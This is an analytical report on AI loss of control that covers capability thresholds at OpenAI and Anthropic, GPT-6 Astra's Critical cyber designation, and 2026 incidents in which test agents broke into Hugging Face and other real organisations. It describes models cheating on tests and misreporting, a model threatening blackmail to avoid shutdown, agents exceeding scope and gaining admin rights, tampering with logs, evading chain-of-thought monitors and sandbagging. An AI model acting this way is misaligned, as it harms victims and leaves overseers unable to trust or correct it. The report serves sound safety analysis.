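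High scores can mislead too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to check how a model got its score before treating it as a measure of ability.

### Do the tests cause the behaviour they find?

Critics of these experiments object that the instructions and artificial settings produce the alarming results. Palisade's agents copied models to other machines because the researchers had told them to. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown, but the researchers had written the emails that told it about both. A critic can reasonably say that the model was completing a story whose ending the researchers had made obvious.

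This objection doesn't work against tests of capability, because a tester has to get the system to try, and a criminal could give it the same instruction. The objection is much stronger against claims about propensity. AISI's own trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence that models spontaneously attempted to replicate or sandbag.

Researchers can reply with a case that nobody staged. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs (about 8%). These actions could have caused real harm and weren't part of the task. But AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, turned off some of their safety filters and set them a task that called for hacking. The incident shows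 that agents can go beyond their task without being told to, but it doesn't show how often an agent that pays invoices would do so.

An artificial setting can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Critics are right that the measured rates of misbehaviour don't carry over to real life, but the true rates could be higher as well as lower.

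### Why there is no single cut-off

Setting a cut-off for these abilities is hard, partly because one can substitute for another. An agent that can't break into the mail server may be able to persuade the manager to hand over the password. The abilities can also depend on each other, since an agent that copies itself but can't hide the copies may lose them all within a day.

Small gains in reliability can also have large effects when a task has many steps. Suppose, for simplicity, that every step of the 32-step attack has the same chance of success and that a single failure ends the attempt. An agent that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time will finish about 30% of its attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 98.4%, it will finish about 60%. A tester who looked only at single steps would see a gain of about two percentage points, though the agent had become twice as likely to complete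 the attack.

How capable an agent must be also depends on how well its target is defended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added, however, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The same model might therefore get through a neglected company network in hours but fail against a bank whose staff watch for intruders around the clock.

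Developers who set a threshold for stronger safeguards therefore have to choose a level of ability without knowing exactly what defences the system will face or how well people will maintain them.

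## At what level of ability are stronger safeguards required?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. It has four parts: a named ability, a test that stands in for it, someone who decides whether the system has reached the level, and a required response. The firm with the office agent could set its own threshold for breaking into company software, and test whether the agent can get past the login of a copy of the billing program. If the agent succeeded in even one of 20 attempts, the accounts manager would declare the threshold crossed, and from then on the agent would run only while somebody watched it.

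Any of the four parts can fail. The copy may be easier or harder to break into than the real program, the manager may not want to lose a useful agent, and the firm may never have worked out how to supervise it. AI companies face the same problems with their own thresholds.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They concern only severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI commits not to release it without strong safeguards. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm, so OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. An internal advisory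 group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table gives Anthropic's own plans, which are less demanding than its recommendations. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

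| Threshold | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
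| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | As for biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or it carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt, as above |
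| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | It helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strong security |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt, as above |
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Keep or improve existing filters, access controls and security |
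| Anthropic: new chemical and biological weapons | It can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | A system with wide access could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | Report the system's abilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk |
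| Anthropic: automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation doubles the rate of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment systematically, research stronger security and publish the findings |

The two companies might not react to the same event. If automation tripled the rate of AI progress, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's test of speed, which requires a fivefold increase. In July Anthropic also excluded from its threshold the case in which AI tools do much of the research but overall progress does not speed up, because each advance has become harder to find. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue. That makes sense if the danger is sudden acceleration, but people could still stop understanding research that machines mostly carry out.

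Most of the seven abilities that could help a system escape control have no level of their own in the table. OpenAI lists self-replication, long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which have possible responses but no High or Critical level. Until 2025, it included self-replication in a tracked category called Model Autonomy. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for self-replication, but a year later the company replaced it with a checkpoint that called for more testing. Neither company now names a level of self-replication at which it must act. Palisade Research's experiment used easy targets, so its results don't prove that either company was wrong to drop its threshold.

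Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to addressing loss of control. It depends on the system's access and how much people rely on it, as well as its abilities. Google DeepMind has also made a voluntary commitment in this area. Stix and colleagues note that it assesses abilities that could help a system "undermine human control".

### How OpenAI applied its threshold to GPT-6 Astra

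On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, the company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. The new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

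The evidence became stronger over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During this test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when a well-protected browser opened a prepared file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of an operating system.

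On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. The threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, but the published examples covered only one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether Astra could do the same in other systems. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range supports OpenAI's judgement. But a company with that much discretion could also use it to avoid designating a model as Critical.

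The consequence of reaching Critical was less clear than the trigger. The framework calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that the company had not worked out what these would be. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a separate security incident, then continued smaller projects under stricter rules. OpenAI designated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same post. That judgment may have been correct, but the company had set the standard, assessed the model and approved its own safeguards.

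Those safeguards had to stop criminals from using Astra and stop Astra from taking harmful action on its own. In tests that tried to talk the models out of their restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 10 attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. To test what the models would do on their own, OpenAI gave them very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding computers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, although Astra might have held back because it recognised that it was being tested.

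OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September to a limited group of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get access within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and accepted that its safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including network defence.

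Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI says that these were adversarial tests and that Astra is generally more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But its greater ability to avoid flags could also explain some of that difference, which makes the result weaker evidence of better behaviour.

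### Duties that come from governments

A company can change its own policy whenever its board agrees, but it can't change the legal duties that governments have begun to add, which Stix and colleagues describe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies it covers to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. Its definition includes reversible losses of control, so a company can't dismiss a scenario just because people could eventually regain control.

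California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely loss of control is. That bill's definition of the term includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so it would cover an office agent that ignored an order to hold a payment.

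These rules concern an outcome, so a developer still has to work out which abilities could cause it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal obligations and names loss of control as a risk it assesses, alongside cybersecurity and dangerous weapons.

### Can developers judge themselves?

The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra against its own interest, but objects that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI", and that outsiders can't tell whether it corresponds to another developer's level. It wants a public registry of systems that have crossed important thresholds, with the evidence for each. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. In OpenAI's safety document for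 GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked area without an outside evaluator.

The companies have accepted part of this criticism. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually judge developers' safety arguments, and its rules bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic requires a full outside review only if a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for one.

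Anthropic has also weakened its promise to stop. Its 2024 policy still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026 it has had to delay only models that cross the automated research threshold, and only in two situations. It must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it keeps a significant lead. It must also delay if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety and its own protections are worse than theirs. If several companies are close together in capability and some are careless, the policy doesn't require a delay.

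Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models. The argument is coherent, but accepting it removes the commitment to pause just when competition makes a voluntary pause least likely. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, and there is some evidence for this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks in 2026, a decision the company described as independent of any security incident.

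### The search for a number

Even an impartial judge would need a way to measure a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research at the time, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, rather than rely on that judgement alone.

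OpenAI's leaders favour a more exact measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers base shared safety limits on it (Pachocki, 2026). The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct word or piece of a word. Lower perplexity therefore means better prediction.

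The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's perplexity figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct word rose from 37% at 0.99 to 45% at 0.8, a modest change that accompanied a very large change in what the models could do. Pachocki expects further abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which. Developers could therefore use perplexity to decide when to stop and test again, but not to predict what a model will be able to do.

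According to InfoCom, Pachocki also acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity score could therefore differ greatly in their ability as agents. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

A week later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They proposed requiring developers to show that they can still monitor their models before passing the first limit, but did not give a figure for that limit or say who would enforce it.

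Researchers don't agree on a figure either. Stix and colleagues found that some definitions place loss of control at the point where AI becomes more intelligent than people, and others at superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". That wording is vague, but unlike a single score, it allows for differences in the defences around the machine.

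### What a safety case would have to prove

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer must show why the system is safe, whereas under a threshold, stronger safeguards apply only after someone finds a dangerous ability. For example, a firm might claim that no large payment can leave its account without a person's approval. To prove this, it would have to trace every route to the bank, including any forgotten script that sends scheduled payments.

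To argue that an AI system won't cause a loss of control, a developer has to show that it lacks the ability, the propensity or the opportunity to do so. Anthropic expects early arguments to rest mainly on a lack of ability. As systems improve, developers will need more evidence about the systems' propensities and about the limits and monitoring placed on them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* describes similar guidelines for reinforcement learning, which OpenAI published in September 2026 and based on alignment, containment and monitoring.

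Evidence about containment is the easiest to collect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has its strongest models try to break out of its research systems and reach the internet. A developer can also measure how quickly it can shut a model down. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to have its own shutdown mechanism. A safety case would also have to show that someone would give the order in time and that no copy of the model was running elsewhere.

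The hardest part is showing that the safeguards don't all fail together. Suppose alignment, containment and monitoring each fail to prevent 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of such actions get past all three. But a model that can recognise tests and hide its intentions might both pass the alignment tests and evade monitoring. If containment failed in the same cases, as many as 10% of harmful actions could get through. A developer therefore can't estimate the combined risk by multiplying the failure rates from separate tests.

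OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. Anthropic warns that a system able to automate AI research might produce much of the evidence about its own safety and be able to manipulate it. A developer would therefore have to check that evidence by means the system could not influence.

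## Are current AI systems under control?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked outside organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. In each case, people were testing how well the agents could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Even so, these cases are the best evidence about control of current systems, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published what went wrong, when their staff noticed and what they could still do about it.

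To keep control of an agent that oversteps its task, people have to detect what it is doing, interrupt it, fix whatever allowed it to overstep, and repair the damage. An organisation can do one of these well and another badly.

### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It said it had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models.

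OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the trouble back to the spring. During training, some agents received tasks they could not finish because they could not access the necessary files. On 12 May, one of them left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents came across such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

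People at OpenAI saw parts of this as it happened. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the store. While repairing it, staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt the store, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

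The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a practice program through one specified flaw. On 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They took passwords and keys, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, some of which they placed in public repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

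OpenAI let two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

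Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and inferred that a grader would also check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating. METR found that most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this grader, and a smaller group mainly to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

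The attack weakened considerably in the early hours of 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including every important coordinator METR identified, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know which. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have stopped them to protect Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

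OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July for a different reason. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over part of its research network. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI ended the evaluation, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

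### The cases at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its model Claude broke into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, affecting three organisations in total. In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access open.

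Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was meant to attack shared its name with a real website. When Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

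In AISI's case, ten of 122 runs led to unauthorised action on the live internet. The agents took 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 July AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and Cyber Daily reports that AISI began to investigate within an hour. According to the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

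| Case | What the agents did without permission | Who noticed, and how soon | How it ended | What harm remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Broke in and took credentials, code and data | Hugging Face, within about two days; OpenAI connected its agents to the attack nine days after it began | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face shut out the rest | Agents had copied private code and data, and Hugging Face had to replace credentials |
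| OpenAI's research network, from 9 July | Tampered with shared software and gained administrator rights | OpenAI, ten days after the first attempt | OpenAI ended the evaluation the next day | OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems; no effect on customer data |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | One model stopped by itself; PyPI removed the harmful package | Agents had taken credentials and reached private data; one organisation could not yet be reached on 30 July |
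| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | Acted against real people and organisations | AISI, within about three days | AISI ended the tests the same day | None known |

### How well did people keep control?

Detection was the weakest point. Hugging Face knew it was under attack a week before OpenAI knew it was the attacker. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and Anthropic found the break-ins only because another company's announcement prompted it to look. It took Anthropic two days to find incidents that had gone unseen since April, so companies that have not done a similar search may well have undiscovered cases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log incidents and have independent researchers examine the worst.

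OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which another system reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also help only if staff acted on it, and they investigated an alert on 27 June and then let it pass. OpenAI's new rules address that mistake more directly than a better alarm would, because staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

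Interruption went much better. OpenAI ended the evaluation within about a day of its alert. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and Pinsent Masons reports that AISI ended its tests and quarantined the test systems. No agent managed to avoid being stopped. The agents ran on computers that these organisations controlled, so the off switch worked once somebody knew to use it. Wiener had worried that people might have such a switch but not know when to use it. In July, the agents finished much of what they had set out to do before anyone knew to stop them.

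Correcting the agents' behavior was harder than switching things off. OpenAI's rebuilt store kept the agents off the internet for about two days. The agents that created the new message board ran on a model that had trained during the weeks when the old board existed, and OpenAI found that the training had rewarded such improvised cooperation. Deleting the board's messages therefore didn't remove the agents' tendency to cooperate in this way. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator rights.

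A similar but smaller incident happened two months later. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI had published its plan for preventing such incidents less than four weeks earlier. The September case means that OpenAI had not yet fixed the problem, but it doesn't prove that the plan was bad, because the plan was still in progress.

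Recovery depends on what the agents took. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, and OpenAI could rebuild its machines. But nobody can be sure of erasing every copy of private data that has been on a public site, even briefly.

### Misconfigured tests or agents that knew better?

Anthropic regards its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argues that Claude had been instructed to attack, had read that it was in a simulation and believed it, and reached real systems only because people had left access to them open. Realistic details are normal in such contests, so a realistic target does not by itself show that something has gone wrong.

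That explanation fits the internal research model, which stopped when the evidence became clear, though only after it had broken in. It fits Mythos 5 less well. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that if it were on the real internet, its plan would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the date on the machines was 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged the environment. It needed an email address to open the account it would use to publish the package, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic concedes that a human contestant would probably have realised by then that this was not an exercise.

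The explanation fits Opus 4.7 worst. In all four runs, the model identified the company as real at some point in its reasoning, but it never stopped. In two of the runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Open access explains how Opus 4.7 reached the company, but not why it continued after identifying the company as real.

The three models' behaviour improved from the oldest to the newest, which Anthropic finds somewhat encouraging, though it warns that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish a trend. The overall rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, also calls for caution. It measures how often a test went wrong in this way, and is weak evidence of how often Claude would attack a real system after stumbling on one. In those six runs, Claude backed off once.

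OpenAI's agents had to get past controls that people had built to keep them in. Even so, an early article was fairly lenient. Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July that the models might not even have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face engineer who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's reading of the agents' reasoning, published four weeks later, contradicts the part about cheating. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and METR found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Saying that the agents knew they were exceeding their scope means only that they said so in their written reasoning and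 went on, whether or not anything in the model was conscious of it.

A few agents held back. One refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and a fellow agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

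The agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the records it studied. These were small trials, and the agents altered the entries to fool the automated grader, reasoning very little about hiding from people. This is somewhat reassuring, but anyone investigating such an incident depends on the same records, whatever the agents' reason for altering them.

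METR's findings have limits. Its researchers could not read about 1,300 very long records in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. That model was one of the two behind the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. METR based its finding that agents recognised their actions as unintended on checks of only 10 to 30 records per sample. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed its questions with METR and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

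Faulty tests explain part of what happened. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. At least tens of thousands of agents were running, so no more than about 6% of them used the board. Most agents had tasks they could do and caused no trouble of this kind.

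But the agents had shown this tendency before the test. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that agents had increasingly probed and broken into the systems around them when they lacked the tools they needed. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time. The website gave it no way to do that, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time from there, and the scoring procedure rewarded it. After enough such rewards, agents were likely to respond the same way to an impossible task in a benchmark. OpenAI itself calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

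AISI's case is harder to classify. The agents were meant to have internet access, and Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told them what they were not allowed to do online. They can hardly have defied a limit that nobody had set. Still, targeting real people was not part of the challenge, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" of a severity it had not anticipated.

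The order of events is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion that the companies staged the incidents to advertise how powerful their models were. Hugging Face had gone to the police before anyone knew whose agents were involved, and according to OpenAI's own account, its staff saw the problem in June and let it continue.

Poor test design probably gave the agents the opportunity and often the motive, while training had given at least OpenAI's research model the inclination. Fixing the tests would prevent a repeat of these incidents. But it would not help with an office agent whose training had rewarded finding a way round every obstacle, if that agent met an impossible task, such as paying a supplier whose bank details were missing.

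### Evidence that people are still in charge

The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in a different configuration from the one ordinary users get. OpenAI tested how often a model would break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers receive. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and describes some of them as preliminary, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Even so, a reduction that large is probably at least partly real. It suggests that the greatest danger at present is inside the laboratories, where the newest models run with the fewest restrictions.

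The companies have also shown that they can stop training and using their models, even when this sets back their own work. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it, and in August it paused some of its other training for two weeks. After the incident of 20 September, it stopped the affected run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

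The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of control, because people detected a propensity in testing and acted on it before the public had access. In the other cases, they reacted to something that had already happened. The pauses also show that commercial pressure had not yet made these systems too valuable to switch off, as it might at a firm that has replaced its bookkeepers with AI.

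No agent is known to have copied its own model to outside machines or resisted an attempt to shut it down, so the companies have shown only that they can stop agents that do not resist.

### The verdicts, and the definitions behind them

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026, before any of these incidents came to light, that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In July the United Nations' scientific panel on AI found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI systems will obey people. In September Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results. Stuart Russell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, say that control is already inadequate.

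These verdicts mostly answer different questions, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Bengio and colleagues asked whether AI systems could escape human control so completely that no one could regain it. The UN panel asked whether science can guarantee obedience, which would be doubtful even if no agent had ever misbehaved. Anthropic estimated the risk from one of its models with safeguards in place. Russell and MIRI judge present methods by the standard that much more powerful systems would require, and by that standard a company has already failed if it learns of its agents' attack from the victim.

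The Hugging Face attack comes out differently under each definition that researchers and lawmakers use.

| Definition of lost control | Does the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible (Bengio and colleagues) | No. Hugging Face shut the agents out in about two days, and OpenAI later shut them down |
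| People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (EU code of practice) | Arguably, for some days. OpenAI could have shut the agents down but did not know that it needed to |
| People cannot reliably achieve a goal they have set (Chin and colleagues) | Yes, if the goal was to keep the agents isolated. No, if it was to be able to end the evaluation |
| A system behaves contrary to its instructions (the Hawley and Blumenthal bill) | Yes. The instructions allowed only one specified way of attacking the target |

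The attack was probably a "deviation" on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, since the known damage seems far below their $1.4 billion threshold for anything worse.

A government using the narrowest definition would have had nothing to act on in July, although hundreds of agents had spent two days inside another company's systems. If it used the broadest, it would have to treat a coding assistant that ignores a formatting rule as the same kind of event. The EU's wording falls between the two and comes closest to describing the real failure, provided that "reliably" includes knowing when to intervene, because an operator with a working switch does not reliably control agents without knowing that they are attacking somebody.

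Some of the disagreement, however, is about facts, which a better definition won't settle. Part of the February verdict, that the relevant abilities existed only in laboratories, is now out of date. The agents of July began in a laboratory but got out, and hundreds of them cooperated for days before their developer noticed. The verdict's central claim, that no system could yet make itself impossible to stop, has held up so far. The evidence for it comes from agents that wrote down their plans in plain language, ran on their developers' own machines and were mostly trying to pass a test.

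## Can people control a system more capable than themselves?

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a system that surpassed people in every relevant ability might hide its plans and move to machines its developer couldn't switch off. According to an influential argument, people couldn't control such a system at all.

### The argument from superior intelligence

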